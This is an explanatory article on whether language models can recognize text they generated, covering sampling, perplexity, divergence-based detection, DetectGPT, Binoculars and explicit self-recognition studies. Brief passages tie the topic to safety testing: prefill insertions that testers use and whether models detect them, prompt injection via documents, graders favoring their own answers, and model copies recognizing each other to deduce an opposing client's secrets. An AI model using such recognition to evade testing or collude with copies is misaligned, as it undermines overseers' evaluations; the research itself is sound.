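# Language models recognizing their own generated text

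## What would it mean for a language model to recognize its own text?

In research on language models, self-recognition is a model's tendency to treat or identify a text as its own more often when it wrote the text than when it did not. Most of the work dates from 2024 onward, and much of it has practical motives. Developers now use models to grade the output of other models, and *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava et al., 2025) warns that a grader able to spot its own answers could favor them. Models also work as agents that read their own notes, web pages and messages from users. A model that confuses these sources may obey an instruction hidden in a document as though its user had given it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) connects this risk with the ability to tell one's own messages from those of others. Safety testers also often write words into a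 model's side of a conversation to see how it continues, which works less well if the model can tell that it did not write them.

### How a model produces text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called its context, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example context "So long and thanks for", after which an illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The example is simplified to four tokens, while a real model spreads its probability over many thousands.

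To turn prediction into writing, a program around the network draws one token at random according to these probabilities. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, T, governs how strongly the draw leans toward the favorites. The network gives each token w a score s(w), and lecture slides from the University of Washington state the resulting probability as

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

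where the sum runs over all tokens w′. If the figures above hold at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 "all" climbs to 0.58 and "that" sinks to 0.02, while at T = 2 they stand at 0.35 and 0.15. As T approaches zero the program always takes the top token.

Suppose the program samples "all". It adds this token to the context, and the network processes the longer sequence and computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. The loop repeats until the text ends. The model's output therefore becomes part of its input, where a token that the program sampled is the same kind of entry as a token that a user typed.

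Developers train such a network in two stages. First they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model. Then they train it further to answer as an assistant, which makes it a post-trained model. The default character it learns to play is called the Assistant. A post-trained model receives conversations in a chat format that divides the context into messages. Each message opens with a role label: system for standing instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model's own turns. Older documentation from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes them as trained on alternating user and assistant turns.

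A role label tells the model whose turn a message is supposed to be. It guarantees nothing about who wrote the words. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, tells them outright that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they may write such messages themselves. Text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, is a prefill. (Anthropic keeps the word for an assistant message at the very end of a request, which Claude then continues. Its models after the 4.5 generation reject a prefill in that narrow sense, but they still accept invented assistant messages further back.)

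The same guide explains why a model remembers nothing of its other conversations. The interface is stateless by default, so every request has to include the whole conversation so far. A trial feature can briefly store a conversation on the server, but the model still receives it as text in its context. Answering a question doesn't change the model's parameters, so a poem it wrote yesterday for another user leaves no trace in it unless the developer later trains it on that poem. If somebody pastes the poem into a new conversation, the model can't recall writing it and would have to recognize it from the text alone, much as a person might recognize their own handwriting on a note they had forgotten writing.

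### Surprise, entropy and perplexity

For every token it reads, a model has the probability it had just given to that token. Surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The example below uses the four tokens "all the fish." as a continuation of "So long and thanks for". The first two probabilities come from Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, and the last two are invented to complete it.

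| Token | Probability | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| fish | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The four surprises add up to 1.88 nats, an average of 0.47 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 1.60. The model predicted these tokens about as well as if it had been choosing among 1.6 equally likely options each time.

Entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. It is the expected surprise, H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all the candidates. At the first position it is 1.21 nats. The token "all" had a surprise of 0.82 nats, a little less than expected, whereas "that" would have had a surprise of 2.53, about twice the expected value. Entropy and surprise are easy to confuse because they share a unit, but only surprise depends on which token actually appears.

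Surprise and entropy bear on recognition because they are equal on average when a program samples text from the model at temperature 1, since the same probabilities determine both the entropy and the draw. Researchers call text on-policy when the model reading it also generated it under the same conditions, and off-policy otherwise. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, at each token of its own chat replies and found a median of 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. The two kinds of text differ in format as well as author, so the gap doesn't measure recognition, but it gives an idea of how confident a post-trained model can be while reading its own replies.

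### Four questions about one sentence

Studies that speak of a model recognizing its own text may be asking any of the following:

- Did a machine write this?
- Did this model write it, rather than another?
- Does this message carry the label of my own turns?
- Did someone else put these words into my turn?

Whether a language model should recognize the sentence "The ferry is late again." as its own text depends on the sentence's history.

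| History of the sentence | Machine wrote it | M wrote it | Carries M's label | Someone put it in M's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M generates it now, as its reply | yes | yes | yes | no |
| M wrote it yesterday; a user pastes it into a user message | yes | yes | no | no |
| M wrote it yesterday; a developer pastes it into M's turn | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Another model wrote it; a developer pastes it into M's turn | yes | no | yes | yes |
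| A person types it into M's turn | no | no | yes | yes |
| A person types it into a user message | no | no | no | no |

Recognizing one's own text is a different skill from detecting machine-written text, but a careless test can confuse the two. If all the comparison texts come from people, a model that only detects machine-like prose will appear to recognize its own. Including comparison texts from other models prevents this. Even when a text has features that identify the model that wrote it, that model may not be able to recognize the text as its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that separate classifiers trained for the purpose attribute text to its source model with high accuracy, while researchers still dispute whether a model can recognize its own.

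The label question is whether a model keeps track of the source that the conversation assigns to a text, which has little to do with writing style. Li and colleagues tested this by putting the same text into an assistant, a user and a system message and measuring how models treated it in each. They acknowledge that the text in the model's role need not have come from the model, so a model could get a perfect result on their test with texts it never wrote.

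The standard term for recognizing inserted words is prefill awareness. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to distinguish assistant-side text that someone supplied or altered from text that the current model produced naturally in the current interaction. By this definition, a sentence M wrote yesterday counts as foreign if a developer pastes it into today's reply. This fits the testers' aim, which is to find out whether the model notices interference.

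In four of the six histories, M receives identical tokens under an identical label. If the rest of the context is identical too, the network performs the same computation in all four, so M cannot distinguish a sentence it sampled from the same sentence typed by a stranger. An insertion can be detectable when its words poorly match what M would have been likely to produce, but a remark about a ferry is unlikely to show much of a mismatch.

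Even careful work can conflate these questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models check words in their own turn against what they had earlier been about to produce, and offers this as a possible explanation of self-recognition. It may well explain how models recognize that words were inserted into their turn. It applies much less well to a poem pasted in from another conversation, because the current context contains no earlier intention to check the poem against unless it also includes the original request.

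### Scoring the answers

Recognition is explicit when the model says who wrote a text. It is implicit when the model's predictions or internal states differ between its own text and other text, whether or not the model says who wrote it. The percentage of correct answers is a very misleading measure of explicit recognition, though it is the obvious one.

Bai and colleagues had ten models write 100 texts each, then asked every model whether it had written each one. Each model had written only 100 of the 1,000 texts, so a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without recognizing any text. The models from DeepSeek, Qwen and xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5, almost never claimed a text, which the researchers call self-denial. GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, erred the other way and claimed nearly half of the texts, which produced many false positives (texts it wrongly claimed as its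 own).

Balanced accuracy repairs the score. It averages two rates, the share of its own texts that the model claims and the share of other texts that it disclaims, so that each counts for half however many texts there are. A model that gives the same answer every time gets exactly 50%. Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of claims that are correct with the share of own texts claimed. Three imaginary models on their set of 1,000 texts show how the measures come apart:

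| Behavior | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Claims half of its own texts and a quarter of the others | 72.5% | 62.5% | 27% |

Only the last of these can recognize its own text, yet it is less accurate than the model that always declines. In the actual results, the ten models averaged 72.3% on texts of about 500 words, well under the 90% baseline, and Bai and colleagues count this among their evidence of failure. But that figure alone is as consistent with weak recognition as with none.

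In tests of prefill awareness, a positive is foreign text rather than the model's own, so a false positive means that the model labeled its own words as foreign. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of inserted passages that ran against its usual preferences, depending on their position, and none of the untampered ones. Balanced accuracy averages the share of insertions flagged with the share of untampered passages left unflagged, so a model that flags 35% of insertions and no untampered passages scores 67.5% despite missing about two insertions out of three.

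Another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), can show whether an overly cautious model still distinguishes its own text from others'. In a reasoning trace that Bai and colleagues print, GPT-5 leans toward "no" because claiming authorship without certainty is unwise. A model like that may have the information to recognize its text but require too much certainty before saying "yes". If researchers can read the probability of a "yes", they can compute the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen text of the model's own gets a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen text by someone else. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model puts "yes" at 4% for each of its own texts and at 1% for all others. If it always gave its likelier answer, it would never claim a text and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, but its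 AUROC would be 1.

### The network and the character

So far "the model" has meant both the network that computes the probabilities and whoever seems to be speaking. *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), presents an influential view that separates the two. It compares a model trained on prediction to the laws of physics, which govern both a goal-seeking animal and a rock without having the animal's goals. On this view, the network can likewise produce any number of characters with beliefs and aims, but it is not itself any of those characters.

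*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to distinguish a language model from the character it plays. A chat system asked to think of an object generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, without settling on an object. If the player regenerates the final reveal, the system may well name a different object. The network never chose an object, although the character it plays had one in mind from the start. This account mainly concerns base models, and it is disputed whether the distinction survives post-training, which singles out the Assistant character for special treatment.

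This distinction makes "my own text" ambiguous. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries under various personas (characters assigned by instruction), then asked the model in its default Assistant character whether it had written them. Its probability of claiming authorship was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. The same network wrote both, so the Assistant is wrong to disown the pirate's summaries if "own" refers to the network, but right if it refers to the character.

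The same ambiguity applies to every generated character, meaning any speaker whose words a model is producing, whether the Assistant, a persona, or a figure in a story. Suppose a model is writing a novel about a detective. The model may have written every chapter so far, or a human novelist may have written them before the model took over a sentence ago. The detective has no access to anything outside the context and no past except what the context supplies. The detective would count as working out where this world came from if the detective's lines attributed the surrounding text to the model more often when the model had written it than when it had not. Could a generated character do that, and from what evidence in the text?

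## How much can a text reveal to the model that produced it?

Suppose a model M reads a text and weighs two explanations: M sampled it at temperature 1, or another author wrote it. To begin with, let M know exactly how both authors write, so that it has two probabilities for every token, p if M was the author and q if the other was. A token favors M if p is higher than q. The usual measure of how strongly it does so is the log-likelihood ratio, ln(p/q), which equals the token's surprise under q minus its surprise under p. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the ratio for the whole text is a sum,

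L = Σ ln(p/q),

where every p and q takes the preceding tokens into account. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that M wrote the text are the log odds before reading plus L.

For example, a language might have only two tokens, a and b, with M writing a with probability 0.9 and the other author writing a and b equally often. Each a then adds ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to the log odds that M wrote the text, and each b subtracts 1.61. Because M seldom writes b, the log odds on its own text rise by an average of 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats per token.

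This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

d = Σ p ln(p/q),

summed over the possible next tokens. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q agree on every token. In real prose both distributions change from one position to the next, but the divergences add up. As *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives, the divergence between two models over a whole text is the expected sum of their divergences at each token. If d stands for the average per token, L grows by d with each token of M's own text, on average. On the other author's text L falls, at a rate that comes from swapping p and q (0.51 nats in the example).

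If M starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it wrote the text, L must reach ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, to bring the odds to even. This takes 6.91/d tokens on average.

| d (nats per token) | Tokens to even odds | Tokens to 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 138 | 197 |
| 0.005 | 1,382 | 1,970 |

Individual texts vary considerably around these averages. When two authors are similar and tokens contribute roughly independently, the variance of L is about twice its mean. After 138 tokens at d = 0.05, the standard deviation is 3.7 nats, so if a text written by M falls one standard deviation below the mean, the odds are still about 40 to 1 against M.

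*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how large d is in practice. The estimated divergence was about 0.1 bits per byte between copies of a small model that differed only in the random seed of their training. The median was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version, and 2.2 between random pairs across different types of model. At roughly four bytes per token, 0.1 bits per byte is 0.28 nats per token, enough to overcome odds of 1 to 1,000 in about 25 tokens. This conversion is only good for the order of magnitude, because the estimates come from a fixed collection of existing texts that neither model in a pair had written.

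The starting odds that a machine wrote a text matter as much as the text itself. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If machines wrote half of all essays, a flag is right 95% of the time. If they wrote only 1%, the detector correctly flags 95 of every 10,000 essays and wrongly flags 495, so a flag is right only 16% of the time.

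More text can overcome a poor starting point if the possible authors write differently. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) treats the detection of machine text as a test of this kind. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the share of machine text that the best test misses shrinks exponentially with length, at a rate equal to the divergence of human text from the model. This divergence is also how far the model's average surprisal on human text exceeds the lowest achievable value. The better a model predicts human text, therefore, the harder its own text is to distinguish from human text.

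### When both explanations predict the same text

So far we have assumed that M is given q, the other author's probabilities. But a base model has learned a single distribution, p. If p is also its only model of how people write, then q equals p. Every token then has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, so L stays at zero and odds of 1 to 1,000 remain 1 to 1,000 however long the text is.

Schnell gives the general form of this limit. If two sources are equally likely beforehand, the best possible reader errs with probability ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two sources assign to each possible text. If the two distributions are identical, TV is zero and the reader is wrong half the time.

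The argument holds even if M doesn't write like a person. Suppose M uses the word "however" twice as often as people do. An outsider with good statistics on human prose could detect the habit, but M couldn't detect it by comparing its text with its own predictions of human prose, because those predictions contain the same error.

Training works against M learning about the error separately. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that if some test can tell a model's continuations from real ones, the test can be used to reweight the model's predictions and reduce its average next-token loss on real text. So if a model has already minimized this loss for its size, no test of limited size can tell its continuations from real ones. The proof concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than that of today's language models, and assumes that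 training finds the minimum, which real training may not do. Still, it indicates that training could use whatever a base model knew about how its own text differs from human text to remove the difference.

Recognition thus requires a separate representation of what the model's own text is like, which the model could get from at least two sources. Its training data may include machine-written documents, perhaps some from its own predecessors. Post-training may also change how the model writes as the Assistant while leaving it able to predict ordinary human text, which would give it two distributions to compare. Consistent with the second possibility, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that commercial detectors often rated text from base models as overwhelmingly human, but not text from their post-trained counterparts.

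### A model that reads itself as it writes

Under the first possibility, suppose that 10% of a base model's training documents were machine-written, and that token *a* has a probability of 0.9 in machine style and 0.5 in human style. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, predicts each token by averaging the two styles' predictions, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each style. Before the first token, it assigns machine style a probability of 0.1, so its probability for *a* is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

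A program samples from this model at temperature 1. If it draws a, the belief rises to 0.09/0.54 = 0.167. If it draws b, the belief falls to 0.01/0.46 = 0.022. The average over both outcomes is 0.54 × 0.167 + 0.46 × 0.022 = 0.1, the same as before the draw.

This is no accident of the numbers. Write B for the belief, m(w) for the probability of token w in machine style and p(w) for its probability in the mixture. After token w the belief is B·m(w)/p(w), and the program draws w with probability p(w). The average new belief is

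Σ p(w) · B·m(w)/p(w) = B · Σ m(w) = B,

since the probabilities m(w) add up to 1. Statisticians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) sets out the same property for a model's predictions: if the model follows Bayes' rule, they do not change on average when it fills in missing data with its own samples.

The belief does change within any single run. Many a's move it toward certainty that a machine is writing, and many b's move it toward certainty that a person is. In the long run, the belief ends up close to certainty in a machine writer for a tenth of the texts and in a human writer for the other nine tenths, although the same model produced every token.

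This is consistent with the steady growth of L on a model's own text. L grew there because the probabilities under the explanation "M sampled this" were the same ones the program was sampling from. In the mixture case, the program samples from a blend of both styles, and neither explanation describes that blend. "Machine-written" refers to the kind of machine text in the training documents. The true explanation, that the text is being sampled from the model's own predictions as it reads, isn't among the candidates.

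*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example of where this can lead. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices without seeing what the expert knew. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because in the records the box the expert opened always had the prize. The probability it assigns to the prize being in box 1 still averages one half across runs, but in each run its prediction is certain, and half of these predictions are wrong.

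Their remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, which leaves its belief about the boxes unchanged. Applied to text, this would mean that the model doesn't use its own tokens as evidence about who is writing or what is true, but still learns from everyone else's. The model would first have to know which tokens were its own, so the remedy requires some form of recognition. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes the corresponding error in language models, which may treat a claim they have just generated as evidence for facts they can't observe.

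### What temperature changes

The average stays constant only if the program samples tokens according to the model's computed probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the zero-temperature limit, the toy model writes only "a", and each "a" multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| Tokens written (all a) | Belief that a machine is writing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
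| 4 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.975 |

Less extreme temperatures have smaller effects. The average belief after one token is 0.106 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.097 at a temperature of 2. The direction of the effect depends on which style is more predictable. In this example, machine style favors the token *a*, and a low temperature produces *a* more often. If people were the more repetitive writers, greedy decoding would make the model believe that a person was writing.

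Older work suggests that machine text was often more predictable than human text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that text was too probable compared with human text when the program always sought the most likely wording or sampled only from the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling). In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito and Callison-Burch (2019) compared unrestricted sampling with top-k sampling and with nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Restricting the choice of tokens made text more convincing to people but left statistical traces that made it easier for software to detect.

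The toy case is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes a calibrated model that updates its belief exactly by Bayes' rule, chooses between two fixed styles and samples at temperature 1. Real models violate several of these assumptions. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that base models grow more uncertain as they continue their own text, whereas the entropy of human text stays stable. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, lowers a model's entropy and worsens its predictions of human text. Any such departure could help a model recognize its own text, but only if the model has also learned what the departure means.

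### Why low surprise does not prove authorship

L is the difference between two surprise values. A reader with only its own value can't calculate L, and that value can be low for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text.

Detectors can mistake formulaic human writing for machine-written text. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. The essays that all seven flagged were especially predictable to a language model. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%.

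Memorization can also make a text easy for a model to predict. A model that has seen the US Constitution many times in training easily predicts each word, though it didn't write it.

High surprise doesn't rule out authorship either, because a model writes in response to a prompt that a later reader may not have. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysics" are predictable words in a reply to that request, but without the request the combination is so odd that the passage scored higher on surprise, as measured with another model, Falcon, than the average human text. The same problem arises when a model is shown its own old poem in a new conversation.

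A better approach is to compare the surprise of a text with the model's entropy. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows that in a long text sampled from a model, the average surprise per token is very probably close to the average entropy. If M has the original prompt, surprise far above entropy is good evidence that M didn't sample the text at temperature 1. Surprise far below entropy is evidence of the same thing. In the two-token language, for example, M's greedy text has a surprise of 0.11 nats per token, while the entropy is 0.33. A match is only weak evidence that M produced the text, because a person could match M's entropy exactly by typing nine a's and a b over and over.

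Two detectors from the early years of ChatGPT supplied the missing half of the calculation in different ways. Both were external programs that read a model's probabilities.

The first, *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023), compared a text with slightly altered versions of itself. The researchers used a second model to produce up to 100 rewrites of each passage, each replacing short spans that covered about 15% of the words. They then subtracted the average log probability of the rewrites from that of the original. They expected a model's own text to sit near a local peak in probability, where most small changes make it less probable, while changes to human text might raise or lower its probability. This comparison should help with formulaic prose, whose rewrites are often just as predictable as the original. It should help less with a memorized passage, because the exact wording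 is much more probable than any rewrite.

In the main DetectGPT experiment, each model scored its own samples against human text. On news articles, DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of 0.97 over five models, compared with 0.83 for surprise alone and 0.57 for entropy. Top-k and nucleus sampling raised the score for surprise alone to 0.87 and 0.92, as one would expect if restricted sampling makes machine text more predictable. All the comparison texts came from people, so these scores don't show that a model could tell its own text from another model's. Detection did work best when the scoring model had also written the text, which is some evidence of a more specific signal.

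Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, used a second model to estimate how much surprise to expect from a text. It divided the text's log perplexity by its log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another. The two models were Falcon-7B, a base model, and its post-trained version. An odd topic raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels. Binoculars labeled a text machine-written if it scored below 0.901, and the capybara passage scored 0.73. In the main tests, the detector caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human ones.

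Binoculars still had trouble with memorized text. It gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76 and classified three of eleven famous texts as machine-written. Hans and colleagues consider this consistent with what the detector measures, which is how likely a similar language model would be to generate the text, since a model may well generate the Constitution. The score can indicate that a machine wrote a text but not which one, since the pair of Falcon models also detected text from ChatGPT. Detection also varied with the source of the text. Binoculars caught about 90% of the GPT-4 replies in an existing dataset but missed 58% of the 129 new replies that Hans and colleagues collected from GPT-4 in March 2024, using prompts from the same dataset.

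## Can models pick out their own writing when asked?

An explicit test asks the model itself to identify its own writing, unlike DetectGPT and Binoculars. In a single presentation, the model reads one text and says whether it wrote that text. In a paired presentation, it reads two texts, one of them its own, and picks the one it wrote. Results since 2024 range from far below chance to well above it, sometimes for the same model, and much of the disagreement comes from how the tests are designed.

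### Security questions

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) worried about what might happen when two parties rely on copies of one model. They imagine copies of the same lawyer on opposite sides of a case. If one copy recognized the other, it could simulate the other's next moves or try to deduce the opposing client's secrets. Their test imitates the security questions that services use to check a customer's identity, such as the name of a kindergarten teacher.

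Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, each wrote 500 questions meant to elicit answers they could recognize as their own. All ten then answered a sample of these questions without being told their purpose. Each model was then shown a question with two, three or five answers, including its own, and had to choose the one it had written. The researchers removed answers that revealed a model's name. They also varied the order of the answers because many models favor a particular position, such as the last for Claude 3 Opus and the first for Llama 3 8B.

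Many of the questions were requests for an arbitrary invention, such as an entity with three unique powers. This is clever because a model with access to its own probabilities could look for the invention it was most likely to produce. But models did no better on questions they had written than on questions written by other models, and no more than five models scored above 70% on any question. Some models scored over 90% on a few questions, often because an answer contained a refusal, a stock opening or unusual formatting.

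Several models scored above chance and several well below it. Given a choice between its own answer and GPT-3.5's, Claude Opus chose its own about 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time, so both models usually picked Claude's answer. The models' preferences were similar enough to form a ranking, which resembled public leaderboards of ability except for GPT-4's position. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked which answer a model preferred, without mentioning authorship. They concluded that the models were choosing the answer they judged best.

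A shared preference can easily be mistaken for a difference in self-recognition. Suppose models A and B judge by the same standard, and both pick A's answer 80% of the time. A then scores 80% and B scores 20%, although neither recognizes its own writing. Averaging the two scores removes this effect and gives 50%. For Claude Opus and GPT-3.5, the average is 59%. The extra 9 points could reflect some recognition, but they would also appear if GPT-3.5 had the same preference as Claude Opus and applied it less consistently.

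Laine and colleagues (2024) got a more favorable result with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves, including whether they can recognize their own text. According to *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), larger models showed some ability on these tasks, and success depended on both the prompt and the model.

### The habit of answering "no"

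Bai and colleagues tested ten models, and most scored below the 90% baseline. Their average accuracy fell from 82.1% on texts of about 100 words to 72.3% on texts of about 500 words. Longer texts should have raised accuracy if the models had been using evidence of authorship.

Part of the decline came from a change in how one model answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that answered "yes" to most of the long texts. The lowest accuracy on those texts, 11.4%, must be Gemini's, because a model can only score that low by answering "yes" to nearly all of them. No model scored below 47.9% on the short texts, so Gemini's accuracy fell by at least 36.5 points. That alone lowers the ten-model average by 3.7 points, over a third of the total decline.

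Bai and colleagues also gave each model a list of all ten candidates and asked which had written the text. The models were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model for 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones, although these families had written only 40%. Only five models ever named themselves on the short texts, and four on the long ones. GPT-4.1 was one of them, but models also often guessed GPT-4.1 for texts it had not written. In their reasoning, models often associated high-quality writing with GPT and Claude, much as the models in Davidson's study had claimed to have written the answers they thought best.

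The yes-or-no results are harder to interpret, because a fixed tendency to answer "no" can hide a model's ability to recognize its own writing. Suppose a model M can calculate the log-likelihood ratio L for each text. L is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and its mean is +2 for M's own texts and −2 for other texts. If M says "yes" whenever L is positive, it does so for 84% of its own texts and 16% of the others.

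But M may reasonably assign a low prior probability to having written any given text, since there are so many other authors. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, L must exceed 6.91 for "yes" to be more likely than "no". Only 0.7% of M's own texts reach that level, so in a test with 100 of them, M would probably answer "yes" to at most one.

| Test | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One text | "Yes" if L is above 0 | 84% balanced accuracy |
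| One text | "Yes" if L is above 6.91 | 50.4% balanced accuracy |
| Two texts, one of them M's | Choose the higher L | 92% correct |

M has the same evidence in all three tests. In the second, it seems unable to recognize its own writing. In the third, its initial doubt cancels out because it applies equally to both texts.

GPT-5 may be a real example. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had five models write short Python programs for three standard sets of problems, then showed each model one program at a time and asked whether it had written it. A third of the programs were the model's own. GPT-5 never said "yes" in 1,668 trials. It declined to answer in 5 to 10% of them, typically explaining that it couldn't know whether it had generated the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed at most 6% of the programs in any set, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed between 58% and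 97%. Raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67% and mainly reflected how reluctant each model was to claim authorship.

Balanced accuracy was between 49.4% and 58.2% for all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Grok had the best result, on a set where it claimed 89% of its own programs and 72% of the others. After a correction for the number of tests, only two results, both Grok's, were clearly above chance. Such figures are fair evidence of weak recognition for a model that often says both "yes" and "no", but they are almost no evidence either way for GPT-5. The probability GPT-5 gave to "yes" for each program might have settled whether it recognized its own, but Barkhordar and Thapa acknowledge that they recorded only the answers.

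### From a hidden signal to a spoken answer

Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced both forms of the test in 2024, had also found single-text recognition near chance for every untuned model except GPT-4. Ackerman and Panickssery later reported that a chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognize its own text, while the base version did poorly, especially when it saw only one text. To explain the weakness on single texts, Zhou and colleagues proposed that the network represents the difference between its own text and other text but loses most of this information when it turns its internal state into an answer.

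The researchers tested three open models with about 8 billion parameters each: a Qwen, a Llama and a DeepSeek model. When asked about single texts, the models averaged between 39% and 49% correct. The researchers then recorded each model's hidden state (the list of numbers its last layer computes just before it answers) for texts whose authors they knew. They used a standard decomposition to find the main directions along which the states lay for a model's own texts, and did the same for another author's texts. They attributed each new text to the author whose directions captured more of its hidden state, then edited the state so that the model would give the corresponding answer.

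Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek. A classifier built from labeled examples identifies who wrote the text, and the edit makes the model output the classifier's answer, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as awakening an awareness that the models already had. The result does show that the hidden state contains information about who wrote the text, but almost any difference in style could provide that information.

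When Qwen read plain texts, its hidden states separated human text, ChatGPT's text and its own text from one another. When the prompt asked whether Qwen had written the text, its own text became more clearly separated from the rest, while human and ChatGPT text became harder to tell apart. The question may have caused the network to sort texts into its own and everyone else's. However, the researchers inferred the change in separation from two-dimensional plots of the hidden states, which can distort distances.

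Accuracy also depended heavily on the comparison text. With the added classifier, accuracy for Qwen's texts was 99.5% against human text, so a study that used only human comparison texts would have reported almost perfect recognition. Accuracy was 94.3% against ChatGPT's texts, 73.5% against the DeepSeek model's, and 65.7% against Llama's.

### What a pair gives away

Testing a model on single texts can miss an ability to recognize its own writing, while testing it on pairs can suggest an ability it lacks. Barkhordar and Thapa ran a paired test on 257 programming problems. GPT-5, which never claimed a program when shown one at a time, chose its own program over Grok's 82% of the time. That result alone would count as strong recognition, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. GPT-5's programs averaged 18 lines and Grok's seven. All of GPT-5's programs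 also had a docstring, a written explanation inside the function, compared with 17% of Grok's.

Claude Haiku scored 84% against DeepSeek-V3 and 32% against GPT-5. Its programs were longer than DeepSeek's in 89% of the pairs, but longer than GPT-5's in only 33%. Across all 14 combinations of judge and opponent, accuracy rose with the share of pairs in which the judge's own program was longer (a correlation of 0.93). DeepSeek, whose programs were usually the shortest, scored around 30% against every opponent.

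These 14 combinations are seven pairs of models, each tested in both directions, so any preference that all the models share should again cancel out in the average, which is 52.6%. Any recognition was small compared with the models' general tendency to claim longer and better documented code as their own.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the obvious clues. They deleted docstrings, comments and type annotations (notes on the kind of data a function handles), replaced local variable names with numbered ones and standardized the formatting, all without changing how many programs passed their tests. GPT-5's accuracy at telling its own programs from Grok's fell from 82% to 45%. A separate classifier trained on the stripped programs still told the two models' code apart 94% of the time, so the code still contained evidence of which model wrote it that GPT-5 did not use when asked.

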